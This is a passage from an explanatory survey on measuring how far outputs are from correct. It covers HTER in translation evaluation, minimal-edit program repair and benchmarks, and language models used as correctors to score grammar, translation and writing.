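HTER's correlations of 0.543 to 0.779 with the ratings mean that it accounts for about 30% to 60% of their variation. Some of the rest comes from a difference between the two tasks, not from editors' mistakes. The workers rated only meaning, whereas the editors also had to correct grammar, so a clumsy sentence with the right meaning could get a good rating and a poor HTER.

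The opposite also happened in a separate set of English-to-Spanish translations from the same WMT evaluation, where some had a perfect HTER of zero but a low rating. The machine's Spanish for "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought" was ungrammatical, but the editor left it alone, so its HTER was wrongly zero. Workers reasonably rated it 43 out of 100.

Another translation with a perfect HTER and a rating of 43 rendered "a straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both are defensible, so the editor was right to leave the machine's version unchanged. The workers saw only the reference and marked the machine's version down for not matching it. Graham and colleagues looked for this problem in Russian-to-English translation and found few good translations with unfairly low ratings.

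On the English to Spanish set, HTER and the workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.678, higher than in most of the nine language pairs. Even so, they produced different rankings of systems for quality estimation, the task of predicting how good a translation is without seeing a reference. In 2013, WMT had ranked these systems by how well they predicted HTER. When Graham and colleagues ranked 17 of them by correlation with the ratings instead, the fifth-place system moved to first and the second-place system fell to seventh. They recommended using ratings in future contests. The teams had entered a contest to predict HTER, so the new ranking doesn't prove that the old winners were bad at that task. But someone who wanted to predict how readers would judge a translation could have chosen the wrong system by relying on the HTER ranking.

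### How much depends on the editor and the language

Editors differ even after the same coaching. The four editors in 2006 had average HTERs ranging from 29.9 to 36.4. This 6.5-point spread is about half the gap between the weak system and the strong one, although some of it may be because the editors corrected different translations.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) gave the same English texts to 18 professional translators, three each for Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. The translators corrected output from Google Translate and from mBART-50, an open multilingual system, without knowing there were two systems. They left about 25% of Google's sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

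Ukrainian output from mBART-50 again needed the most edits, while Dutch and Italian needed the fewest, even though the model had trained on broadly similar amounts of translated text for all six languages. This suggests that Google's system did not do worse on Ukrainian than on Italian simply because it had less Ukrainian training data. Sarti and colleagues observed that languages less related to English, or with more complex word forms, tended to need more editing.

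Part of this difference may be a real difference in quality, and part may come from counting words. In a language that marks gender and case on most words, replacing one noun can mean changing the endings of the adjectives around it, and TER counts each changed word. The overall pattern stayed the same when characters were counted instead, so word counting can't be the whole explanation. With only three translators per language, some of the difference may also come from their personal habits. A company that finds an HTER of 10% in Dutch and 20% in Ukrainian therefore can't conclude that its Ukrainian translations are twice as wrong.

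The edit rate also depends on the instructions. Sarti and colleagues asked for translations of publishable quality, not for the fewest possible edits. Researchers often call the resulting rate HTER, but it can include improvements that the smallest fix would leave out.

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* shows how much two groups of editors can differ when given instructions of this kind. Sixteen experts in language technology and four people with a background in translation or linguistics corrected French translations of research abstracts about language technology. The experts mostly worked on abstracts of their own papers. Everyone was asked to make the text clear and acceptable for a French-language journal. The table shows the average number of edits per 100 words for three commercial translation systems.

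| Editors | DeepL | Systran | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-technology experts | 13.8 | 19.7 | 24.4 |
| Translators | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

Both groups ranked the systems in the same order, but the experts made about twice as many edits. The gap between DeepL and eTranslation is 10.6 points based on the experts' edits and 3.5 based on the translators'. The groups did not correct exactly the same abstracts, which may explain some of the difference.

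To see what the experts' extra edits achieved, the researchers marked the errors in 24 texts that both groups had corrected. They scored each text out of 100, deducting more for more serious errors. The machine translations averaged 61.67, the translators' corrections 77.91 and the experts' corrections 87.22. The translators left 131 of the machine's errors unchanged and the experts left 68, so many of the experts' extra edits were necessary. But the experts also replaced correct wording with other correct wording 99 times, compared with 49 for the translators.

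The translators' low edit rates look like careful minimal editing, but they came partly from missing errors, perhaps because the translators did not know the technical terms. The experts made more of the necessary corrections but also more unnecessary ones. The true fix size is therefore unknown for either group. An evaluator can compare systems more safely by giving the same editors a mixture of all the systems' output, but the measured gap between systems will still depend on who the editors are.

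Even a good translation does not necessarily score zero. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, mixed segments by professional translators with machine-translated ones. They told ten translators at an insurance company that a machine had produced everything, and instructed them to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

In the German-to-French texts, the company's translators made 7.42 edits per 100 words to the professional translations and 7.99 to the machine translations. For Italian, the rates were 3.67 and 3.81. Only English had a clear gap, with 2.22 edits for the professionals and 4.71 for the machine. Some edits corrected real mistakes by the professionals, such as wrong terms. Others may have come from mixing human and machine translations, because the two sometimes used different words for the same thing and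 an editor would want to make them consistent. Without the professional translations for comparison, a reader might take the machine's 7.99 in French as evidence that it was much worse than a human.

### What WMT uses now

Although researchers still use HTER to measure editing effort, WMT now judges the quality of translations by asking people to mark errors and give ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators used error span annotation (ESA) for 14 of the 16 language pairs. They marked each error in the text, labelled it as minor or major, and then rated the whole segment from 0 to 100. For the other two pairs they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators also label the type of each error and the score is calculated from the number and severity of the errors.

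Neither method asks annotators to write a correct version, so there is no smallest fix to count. Annotators instead record how severe each error is, which a count of edits leaves out. But a developer who disagrees with a rating has no corrected text to compare with the original. Annotators also often disagree about where the errors are. Lavie and colleagues calculated how much the marked errors overlapped for the 14 language pairs with two sets of ESA annotations, giving partial credit when the location matched but the severity didn't. The average overlap was 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the overlap for English to Japanese was 12.

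WMT still used TER in 2025, but to measure the cost of a correction and not the quality of a translation. In one contest, automatic systems had to improve 6,000 translated segments in six language pairs with as few changes as possible. They received the original text, its translation and information about the likely errors. Lavie and colleagues measured the improvement with COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations, and calculated

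gain-to-edit ratio = (COMET after correction − COMET before) / TER between the two versions

A system gets a high ratio if it improves the translation a lot with few edits, but the contest ranked systems by the improvement alone and used the ratio only as extra information. The winner had language models translate the text again instead of making minimal corrections, and this raised the COMET score by an average of 0.020. For English to Icelandic, the winner raised the score by 0.037 and the runner-up by 0.032, but the runner-up's ratio was about twice as high. Only these two of the six entries improved the translations on average. Most of the original translations came from language models and were already good, so there was less to correct and more opportunity to do damage.

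The correction contest was not among the three evaluation tasks for the October 2026 conference. In a new task, WMT (2026) instead asked systems to decide whether a segment needs any correction, which means judging only whether the fix size is zero. The correct answers come from people's ratings, and a segment counts as free of errors if it scores at least 85 out of 100 and the annotator marked no error in it. WMT planned to collect these ratings with a version of ESA that shows annotators three systems' translations at once.

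Human correction is now also used to produce the references. In earlier years, professional translators wrote WMT's references from scratch, but for 2026 WMT encouraged them to correct a machine's draft instead. This could bias any score based on edit distance, because the corrected draft is nearly a targeted reference for the system that wrote it but an ordinary reference for every other system. Two equally good translations could get different scores. To avoid this, anyone who calculates TER with such references would need to find out which system wrote the drafts, then either leave that system out of the ranking or make a targeted reference for each of its competitors.

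## Searching for the nearest correct program

A computer can do much of the judging of whether a corrected program is good enough, whereas editors have to judge a corrected translation themselves, and they disagree. A programmer writes tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. The computer runs the corrected program on all of them in seconds, so nobody has to list the correct programs in advance.

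The smallest fix can still be hard to find. For syntax errors, *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (2025) uses the grammar, which describes all valid texts, to represent every valid text within a chosen number of edits of the broken one. Tests provide no such description of the programs that pass them, so a repair tool has to change the program and run it to check the result. A survey of automated repair by Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describes the usual procedure, in which the tool looks for suspicious places, such as lines that run more often in failing tests than in passing ones, and tries changes there until a version passes every test.

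The number of possible combinations of changes grows quickly with the number of places changed. If a program has 20 suspicious places and the tool can try 50 changes at each, there are 1,000 ways to change one place, 475,000 ways to change two and over 142 million ways to change three. Professional programmers usually write code that is almost correct, which keeps the search short, but Gao and colleagues point out that beginners often don't.

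### Borrowing from students who got it right

One advantage of beginners' programs is that thousands of people solve the same exercise. In *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (2018), Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger use this to repair a student's program with pieces of other students' correct programs. They first described their tool, Clara, in 2016.

One exercise asks for the derivative of a polynomial. The input [6.3, 7.6, 12.14] stands for 6.3 + 7.6x + 12.14x², so the answer is [7.6, 24.28]. If the derivative is zero, the program should return [0.0]. One student wrote this:

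```
def computeDeriv(poly):
    new = []
    for i in xrange(1, len(poly)):
        new.append(float(i*poly[i]))
    if new == []:
        return 0.0
    return new
```

The only mistake is that the program returns the number 0.0 instead of the list [0.0]. Clara finds the fix as follows:

1. It runs all the correct programs on the test inputs and records the values of their variables. Two programs belong to the same cluster if they have the same loop structure and their variables pair up, with both members of each pair taking the same values in the same order. One student may call the answer "result" and another "deriv", but if both lists grow from [] to [7.6] to [7.6, 24.28], they match.
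2. It collects the different ways in which students in a cluster wrote each step. For this exercise, Gulwani and colleagues found 15 ways of extending the list and six ways of returning it.
3. It goes through the wrong program and lists the options for each variable at each point. Keeping an expression that already gives the right values costs nothing. Replacing it with one from the cluster costs the number of edits between the two expressions' syntax trees.
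4. It chooses one option for every variable at every point, so that the total cost is as low as possible and the choices fit together. For example, it can't treat "new" as the answer in one line and "poly" as the answer in another.
5. It repeats this for every cluster and keeps the cheapest repair.

The cost of a repair is therefore

cost = the sum of d(old expression, new expression) over all variables and points in the program

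where d is the tree edit distance. Here Clara replaces 0.0 with [0.0]. Gulwani and colleagues divide the cost by the number of nodes in the student's tree, which gives this repair a relative size of 0.03. Another student was further off:

```
def computeDeriv(poly):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(poly)):
        result[i] = float(i*poly[i])
    return result
```

This program crashes because it assigns values to positions in an empty list. It also starts at the wrong coefficient and doesn't handle a derivative of zero. Clara's repair changes three expressions and has a relative size of 0.24.

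### What the distance tells a teacher

Gulwani and colleagues tested Clara on three exercises from an MITx online course, using 12,973 correct programs to repair 4,293 wrong ones that students submitted later. Clara repaired 97.4% of them, but this figure means little by itself because Clara can always replace the student's whole program with a correct one that has the same loop structure. The repair sizes are more informative, with about 68% of repairs having a relative size below 0.3 and 25% below 0.1. Another 436 attempts were empty, so the relative size of their repairs was infinite.

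Gulwani and colleagues also read 100 of the repairs. They judged that 72 were the smallest and most natural fix and that nine included an unnecessary change. Eleven were correct but did not follow the student's idea. In the other eight, they couldn't tell what the student's idea was.

A small repair shows a teacher that the student's approach works and which expression to discuss. A large repair may mean that the student has no workable plan, or that the student has a good plan nobody else used. Suppose the exercise is to return every other element of a sequence, starting with the first. In Python, `aTup[::2]` does this without a loop. A student who writes `aTup[1::2]` starts one element too late and only needs to delete the `1`. But if every stored solution uses a loop, Clara can't repair this program at all, and a tool that compares whole programs would recommend rewriting it.

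In the MITx data, only 35 attempts had no stored solution with the same loop structure. A new exercise would have fewer stored solutions.

Even when the structure matches, Clara's repair may copy arbitrary choices from the nearest stored solution. One student's program checked whether a sequence had one element and then whether it had none, returning it unchanged in both cases. The nearest correct program made these checks in the opposite order, so the repair Clara gave the student included swapping them. The swap didn't change the answer but made the repair larger.

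Gulwani and colleagues then asked 52 volunteers to solve six exercises with Clara's help. The volunteers rated its usefulness at 3.4 out of 5 on average, but 41 of them considered themselves experienced programmers, and beginners might have answered differently. In 403 of the 1,503 cases where Clara gave feedback, the repair's size was over 100 by Clara's measure, so it showed general advice on solving the exercise instead. Gao and colleagues suggest that students can also benefit from a partial repair, which makes a few more tests pass without giving away the whole solution.

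### A better search gives a smaller number

The measured distance depends on how well the tool searches. Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5*, trained a small language model on pairs of wrong and corrected programs from an online programming course. For each of 2,918 wrong programs, they had the model write 100 candidate fixes, ran them against hidden tests and kept the passing one closest to the original.

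The closest stored correct program was 37.5 character edits away on average. The students' own later corrections averaged 11.3 edits, and the model's closest candidates averaged 6.8. The 6.8 average leaves out the 8% of programs that the model failed to repair, which may have needed larger fixes. Even so, measuring to the nearest stored solution clearly made many programs look much further from correct than they were.

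*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) measures how far language models' failing programs are from a standard solution. It notes that this distance overstates the size of the smallest fix when another correct solution is closer. The distances were still large enough to suggest that most of these programs needed changes to more than a few tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

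### Patches that only satisfy the tests

A weak set of tests can make the fix look too small. Suppose the only test for the second derivative program has the input [5.0] and the expected output [0.0]. The program crashes on this input. Changing its first line from `result = []` to `result = [0.0]` makes the test pass, because the list now has one position to fill. But the program still crashes on [6.3, 7.6, 12.14], which needs more positions. The measured fix changes one expression, while Clara's correct repair changes three.

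Xiong and colleagues call a patch (the set of changes made in a repair) "plausible" if it passes all the tests, and "correct" if it fixes the bug and does nothing else. If the tests are right, every correct program passes them, but some wrong ones may too. A tool that relies on weak tests and has too few correct programs to compare with may therefore report a fix that is too small or too large.

Xiong and colleagues studied 139 patches that older repair tools had made for real Java projects, and 110 of them were wrong even though they passed the tests. In one case, a program for replacing text crashed if its list of replacements had an empty entry. The correct fix skips the empty entries. A tool called Nopol instead made the program run or skip the whole replacement loop depending on a setting called "repeat". This setting happened to have one value in all the tests that had passed before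 the patch and the other value in all those that had failed, so the patched program passed every test.

### Changes in the text and changes in behaviour

Bad patches might be detectable by how much they change the program. Syntactic distance measures changes in the program's text or syntax tree, while semantic distance measures changes in what the program does. The two distances can differ greatly, since changing one digit in a program can make every answer wrong.

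*Program Repair via Direct State Manipulation* (Hu, Evavold and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that should find the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in a list but skips the first number because its loop starts at position 1 instead of 0. The syntactic distance to the correct program is one node. The program's answer is wrong only when the first number is the largest or the smallest, which happens for two-thirds of lists with three different numbers in random order but only 2% of lists with 100. The share of wrong answers therefore depends on which inputs the evaluator chooses, while the syntactic distance stays the same.

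Semantic distance can also favour the wrong patch. For the list 9, 5, 4, the program answers 1 instead of 5. Given only this test, a repair tool called Qlose, which considers both kinds of distance, changed `max - min` to `max - min + 4`. This adds two nodes to the tree, while the correct fix changes only one. But the wrong patch changes only the final answer and no intermediate values. The correct fix makes the loop run once more and changes the maximum along the way, so it looks like a larger change in behaviour. Qlose needed two more tests to find the correct fix.

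Hu and colleagues addressed this by letting the user correct a value in the middle of a run. For example, a student who sees that the maximum is 5 after the first pass through the loop can change it to 9, and the tool then looks for a program that produces 9 at that point. From a single run, the tool correctly repaired about two-thirds of 17 test programs, while methods that used only the expected output repaired none.

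Xiong and colleagues tested whether either kind of distance could separate correct patches from wrong ones. Their syntactic distance was the number of tree nodes that the patch inserted or deleted. For semantic distance, they listed the statements that the program executed before and after the patch and calculated

distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer list)

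then averaged the result over the tests. They looked for a cut-off that would reject 56.3% of the wrong patches, the share that their own method rejected. With syntactic distance, this cut-off also rejected 66.7% of the correct patches, which is worse than choosing at random. With semantic distance, it rejected 43.3% of them.

Their own method rejected no correct patches because it treats passing and failing tests separately. Correct patches changed the runs of passing tests by 0.02 on average and those of failing tests by 0.19. For wrong patches, the averages were 0.25 and 0.33. A plain average over all the tests penalizes a patch for changing failing runs, which a repair has to do.

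The method did worse on patches written by developers, wrongly rejecting 16 of 194. In ten of these cases, the passing tests behaved almost as before, but the program reached its results through different statements. Xiong and colleagues point out that a measure that works poorly as a cut-off for patches to many bugs may still be useful for ranking patches to the same bug.

### Planting bugs to know the smallest fix

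The size of a patch shows how much the repairer changed. It equals the program's distance from correct only if the patch is correct and as small as possible, which is usually impossible to confirm. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with correct programs and inserting bugs into them.

In the simpler part of the benchmark, a language model changes one line of a correct program. Chai and colleagues keep the result only if it fails the tests, so the smallest fix is one line. They then combine up to four such bugs in one program, placing them at least three lines apart so that the fixes are unlikely to interfere. For most bugs that cover several lines, they also check that restoring only some of the lines does not make the tests pass.

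The models under evaluation then try to repair the programs, with instructions to change as little as possible. Their patches get two scores:

precision = necessary lines changed / all lines changed

recall = planted bugs fixed / all planted bugs

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs and the model fixes both by rewriting ten lines. Recall is 100%, but precision is only 20% because changing two lines would have been enough. To check each bug separately, the benchmark software combines the model's edit for that bug with the known fixes for the others, then runs the tests. A model that fixes one of two bugs therefore gets a recall of 50%, even though its program still fails. The precision score allows one or two extra lines per bug if the model's fix needs them.

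The table shows results, in percent, for some of the models on 484 programs with multi-line bugs. All four models now have successors.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 fixed almost the same share of the bugs, but a larger proportion of GPT-5.5's changes was unnecessary. Both models started from the same programs, at the same distance from correct, so the gap in precision comes from how the models edit. Instructions also affect how they edit. In a separate test on single-line bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points when Chai and colleagues stopped asking for minimal changes. Giving models more attempts and showing them the test results helped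 them fix more bugs but did not make their patches more precise.

Experienced Python programmers rated how well targeted the patches were, and their ratings correlated with precision at 0.72. The scores still have flaws, because the benchmark includes only one fix for each bug. Among patches that passed the tests, about one in six had a recall below 100%, a fifth of them because the model's fix was different but just as small. A few other patches lost precision because they repaired a real bug in the supposedly correct program.

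Wrong patches that pass the tests are a smaller problem here than in the 2018 study. Chai and colleagues took 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, where only four failed the hidden tests. These patches came from contest exercises with thorough tests, and the models started from programs that were nearly correct. The four that failed had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the others. This suggests that large rewrites are more likely to contain errors that the tests miss, but four cases are too few to be sure.

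### Training a repairer to leave code alone

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) also found widespread over-editing, and *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) rewards small edits to reduce it. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead changed how models learn from examples of repairs. They lined up 1,535 wrong programs with their corrected versions and marked the tokens that stayed the same. During training, mistakes on these tokens counted twice as much as mistakes on others, which encouraged the model to copy whatever did not need fixing.

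In one example, a loop should skip an unsuitable option and go on to the next, but the command `break` ends the loop. The smallest fix replaces `break` with `continue`. The original model rewrote the surrounding code and failed the tests. After ordinary training, it passed the tests but added an unnecessary check for empty values. After PAFT training, it changed only that word.

Yang and colleagues counted the character edits between each wrong program and the model's patch, then averaged the counts over the patches that passed the tests. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, PAFT reduced this average from 142.9 to 80.7 for the small model DeepSeek-Coder. The share of bugs the model fixed on its first attempt rose from 5.8% to 10.1%. The extra weight on unchanged tokens accounted for only part of the gain, because PAFT also changed other parts of the training. Doubling the weight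 again made the results worse, probably because the model then made too few edits.

To check the measure, three annotators with doctorates in computer science compared pairs of patches for 50 bugs and chose the more reasonable one. Character edit distance agreed with their choices much better than the number of changed lines or tokens did. But the annotators had instructions to prefer patches without unnecessary changes, so the study can't show that programmers would choose smaller patches on their own.

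The bugs in the collection stayed the same, so the drop from 142.9 to 80.7 also doesn't mean that the Java programs became less wrong. Each average covers only the bugs that the model fixed, so comparing models is even harder. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 fixed 40.6% of the bugs on its first attempt, with an average of 158.3 edits. It may have rewritten more than necessary, or it may have fixed harder bugs that needed more edits.

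Taking the smallest passing patch from ten attempts lowered the average to 95.5 for the original DeepSeek-Coder and 48.9 for the PAFT version. To measure how far each program was from correct, an evaluator could go further and pool the patches from all the models, run additional tests on them, and keep the smallest one that still passes for each bug. The result would still be an estimate, but it would depend less on any one model.

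## Letting a language model write the correction

Running tests shows whether a repaired program works, but a letter or a translation has no tests to run, and human editors are slow. An evaluator can instead tell a language model to correct each output with as few changes as possible. A program then measures the distance between the output and the correction:

score of x = d(x, M(x))

The score is d(x, M(x)), where x is the output, M(x) is the model's correction and d is a distance such as edit distance. If the correction is acceptable, the score can't be smaller than the size of the smallest fix, but it can be larger if the model over-edits. Under-editing can make the score too small.

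The score also depends on what the evaluator gives the model besides the output. If the correct dose is 5 mg and the model gets only the sentence "Take 50 mg twice daily", nothing in the sentence shows that the dose is wrong. The model leaves it unchanged, and a tenfold overdose gets a perfect score of zero. The model can find the error if it also gets the prescription or, for a translated leaflet, the original text. A reference also shows the correct dose, but the model may copy the reference's wording where the output's wording was fine.

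### Correcting without a reference

Östling, Kurfalı and Caines (2025), in *LLM-based post-editing as reference-free GEC evaluation*, tested the method on tools for grammatical error correction (GEC). They used 15 versions of the same English sentences: the output of 12 tools, the uncorrected originals and two sets of human corrections. People had already ranked these versions. The researchers then had ten language models correct them, prompting each model to make "minimal modifications" that would make each sentence fully grammatical and natural, and to return perfect sentences unchanged. The less a model changed a version, the better that version's score.

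The table shows how closely the resulting rankings matched people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. For the first column of results, the model corrected the original sentences without seeing any tool's output, and a program compared every version with that one correction.

| Model | Output not shown | Output only | Output and original sentence |
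|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.28 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Command A 111B | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Scoring outputs against a correction written in advance worked badly because versions that reworded sentences for fluency got low scores. Vadehra and colleagues had the same problem with human references. With both the output and the original sentence as input, nine of the ten models reached correlations between 0.92 and 0.96.

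The smallest model did better without the original sentence, although it then couldn't detect whether a tool had changed the meaning. This suggests that cautious grammar correction was enough to rank these tools. It would not be enough for a tool that often changed the meaning while keeping the grammar perfect.

The scores were less reliable for single sentences. GPT-4o's rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.54 with people's rankings. Leaving ties aside, it put two versions of a sentence in the same order as people about 77% of the time. A developer could use such scores to choose between tools, but not to decide which of two corrections of a sentence is better.

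A model can also list the changes it would make without writing out the corrected text. Ma, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *From Model-centered to Human-Centered*, call the number of suggested changes the Revision Distance. In their test without references, GPT-4 suggested revisions that would bring a text closer to an unwritten ideal version. The test used 41 pairs of responses to writing tasks, with the preferred response in each pair already known. GPT-4 suggested fewer revisions for the preferred response in 76% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 86%.

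Unlike a single score, the list shows a writer what to change. However, *MindCopilot* criticizes Revision Distance for counting every item on the list equally. The grammar study supports the general idea of scoring a text by a model's corrections, but people agree more about what is wrong with a sentence's grammar than about how to improve an email.

### When a reference helps

Östling and colleagues also gave eight of the models a human correction of each sentence in place of the original. For seven of them, the resulting ranking matched the human ranking less closely. The models could already correct the English sentences without a reference, so the human correction added little information.

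Their Swedish results showed the opposite. They compared the size of four models' corrections with the size of a human annotator's corrections to the same sentences. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.40 when the models received the original sentence, and between 0.49 and 0.58 when they received a minimal human correction as a reference instead. The Swedish sentences came in random order, and only the person who wrote the reference had seen the surrounding text, so the reference contained information that could not be recovered from the original sentences alone. The annotator had used the same reference, which probably also raised the agreement.

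Ma and colleagues also tested Revision Distance with references. On emails, letters and articles, GPT-4 suggested an average of 3.20 revisions for the weaker of two models and 2.79 for the stronger. The difference was 13% of the weaker model's score, the same as for ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with the reference. Ma and colleagues nevertheless argued that their measure separated the models more clearly than older metrics did. Even a wider gap would not show that the measure was more accurate.

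### Why a simple count of shared letters was enough

Once the model has written a correction, a program still has to measure how far it is from the output. Östling and colleagues compared Levenshtein distance in characters with two measures of overlap. One was chrF++, a translation metric that combines shared runs of characters with shared words and word pairs. The other was simpler:

similarity = number of six-character runs found in both texts / number found in either text

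The rank correlation with people's judgements, averaged over models and prompts, was 0.63 for Levenshtein distance and 0.85 for each of the other two. Moved text may be one reason for the gap, since Levenshtein distance has no single edit for moving text. If a model swaps the two lines of the medicine leaflet, the versions still share 33 of their 45 distinct six-character runs, a similarity of 0.73.

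The overlap measures severity no better than Levenshtein distance does. Correcting "50 mg" to "5 mg" in the five-word instruction gives a similarity of 0.50, and correcting "twise" to "twice" gives 0.45, so the misspelling looks slightly worse than the overdose. *LocQE* (2026), which learns to score translations from reviewers' corrections, uses chrF++ because TER is unstable on short texts. It subtracts an extra 20 points if the reviewer corrected a number, a web address or a term that should have stayed untranslated.

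### Rewriting an answer to make its own reference

A reference written in advance is of little use for open-ended tasks such as finishing a story, because a good ending may share nothing with the reference. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a model rewrite the answer and uses the rewritten version as the reference. In one example, a response converted 15 °C to 77 °F, and the rewritten version corrected this to 59 °F. A judge model then scores the original answer with the rewritten one beside it, or a program counts the words the two versions share.

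GPT-4's ratings of story endings had a correlation of 0.24 with people's ratings. Giving it a human-written reference lowered the correlation to 0.18, while giving it a rewritten one raised it slightly to 0.25. For translation, human and rewritten references worked about equally well, probably because the human references already resembled the translations. HTER uses targeted references for much the same reason, but a person writes them.

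In RevisEval, though, the model is prompted to improve an answer and to leave a good one alone, but not to make few changes, so the method does not measure the smallest fix. To compare two answers, the model rewrites one of them, chosen at random, using the other for guidance. It then compares both answers with the rewrite, which serves as the reference. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewriting each answer separately, but found that this favoured whichever answer the reference came from.

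The benefit varied with the task. On three collections of paired answers, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences 78.1% of the time with rewritten references and 74.9% without any. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot factual and logical errors, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.0%, though it fell slightly on the coding questions. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 69.4% to 70.9%; a model is unlikely to correct an answer to a problem it can't solve itself.

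### Keeping only the corrections that help

A model that looks for errors often reports some that aren't there. In *MQM-APE*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024) check each reported error by correcting it and seeing whether the translation improves. In their example, a translation system rendered a Chinese sentence meaning "Mike goes to the bookstore" as "Jerry went to the bookstore". The model reported four errors and then corrected each one separately.

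| Reported error | Translation after correcting it | Better? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jerry" (major) | Mike went to the bookstore | Yes |
| "bookstore" (major) | Jerry went to the library | No |
| "went" (minor) | Jerry goes to the bookstore | Yes |
| "to" (minor) | Jerry went the bookstore | No |

The method keeps only the errors whose correction helped. It then scores them on the MQM scale, which deducts 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor error, and never goes below −25. In the example, the score improves from −12 to −6.

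Lu and colleagues tested eight openly available models on 106,758 translated segments from the 2022 WMT evaluation. For seven of the models, removing the rejected errors made the ranking of translation systems agree better with human experts' scores, and for the eighth it made no difference. The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B, which put 83.2% of pairs of systems in the right order, up from 77.4%. Removing errors at random made the scores of individual segments less accurate, so the benefit did not come simply from reporting fewer errors.

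Even after this check, most of the reported errors were in the wrong place. Only 21% of the words the best model flagged were part of an error that human experts had marked. The check also can't find errors that the model missed. The same model reported the errors, corrected them and judged the results, so if it misinterpreted the Chinese word as "library", it could make the same mistake at all three steps.

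Later results suggest that corrections help less when the translation is already good. Lu and colleagues' corrections improved translations on average for all eight models, according to two automatic metrics. In WMT's 2025 correction contest, where most of the translations were already good, most entries did not improve them on average.

### Rewriting what was already right

Models that revise good text often polish its style. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models translate literary texts and then improve their own translations. 98% of human reviewers preferred the revised versions for fluency, but opinions on whether they conveyed the meaning better were much more mixed. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its translations, an automatic judge's fluency score rose by 2.6 points while the accuracy score fell by 0.2.

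The table shows how much of the text some of the models changed in their first revision. The quality score, from 0 to 100, comes from the same automatic judge.

| Model | Quality before revision | Changed, one sentence at a time | Changed, whole document at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 27.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 17.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.0 | 27.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 21.6% | 5.8% |

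GPT-5.2 had the best translations, but it changed more when revising than Qwen2.5-72B, whose translations were much worse. GPT-4o changed about 15 times as much when it revised the same translations sentence by sentence. The amount of revision therefore reflects the models' editing habits and how much text they revised at once, as well as how wrong the translations were.

The model in this experiment was told to write a better translation, but it was not told to make minimal changes. Asking for minimal changes reduces the problem but may not remove it. In the Swedish study, the human annotator left 46% of the sentences unchanged, while Command A, instructed to make minimal modifications, left only 27%. The model may have corrected some errors the annotator missed, but it may also have changed good sentences. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) also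 reports that models' corrections differ greatly in wording but little in meaning, and attributes most of the differences in wording to equivalent rephrasing.

Research on detecting machine-written text gives more evidence that the amount of rewriting depends on style. Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *RAIDAR*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite texts and found that it changed human writing more than machine writing. One person's restaurant review had nothing wrong with it but was informal, with slang and the words "THE BEST BURGER EVER". The model replaced almost all of it with a smooth, formal sentence, but changed only a few words of a machine-written review with the same content.

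Mao and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance between each text and its rewritten version to guess whether a person or a model wrote the text. Detection scores ranged from 60 for news to 95 for computer code, where 100 is perfect. Part of the difference in distance between human and machine texts could come from real mistakes, since people make more typing errors than models do. But when a text is already correct, a measure of correctness should not depend on who wrote it.

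GECScore, one of the detection methods that Perrone and Romano (2026) review in *ARB*, detects machine writing by measuring how similar a text is to a grammar-corrected version of itself. Östling and colleagues use almost the same measurement to score grammar tools, so a tool could get a good score partly because its output reads like a language model's.

*Learn-to-Distance* (2026) offers a geometric explanation in which machine-written texts occupy a small region within the space of all human writing. Rewriting a human text moves it into that region, while a machine-written text is already there and moves less. The proof assumes that machine writing has this shape, so it explains the pattern but is not independent evidence for it.

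The evidence is weaker on whether a model prefers its own writing to that of other models. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) hypothesizes that a model changes its own text least. In Mao and colleagues' tests, rewriting by GPT-3.5 Turbo distinguished human writing from LLaMA 2's at least as well as from GPT-3.5 Turbo's own, on code, reviews and research abstracts alike. Comparing a person's text with a model's is therefore more likely to be biased than comparing the texts of two models.

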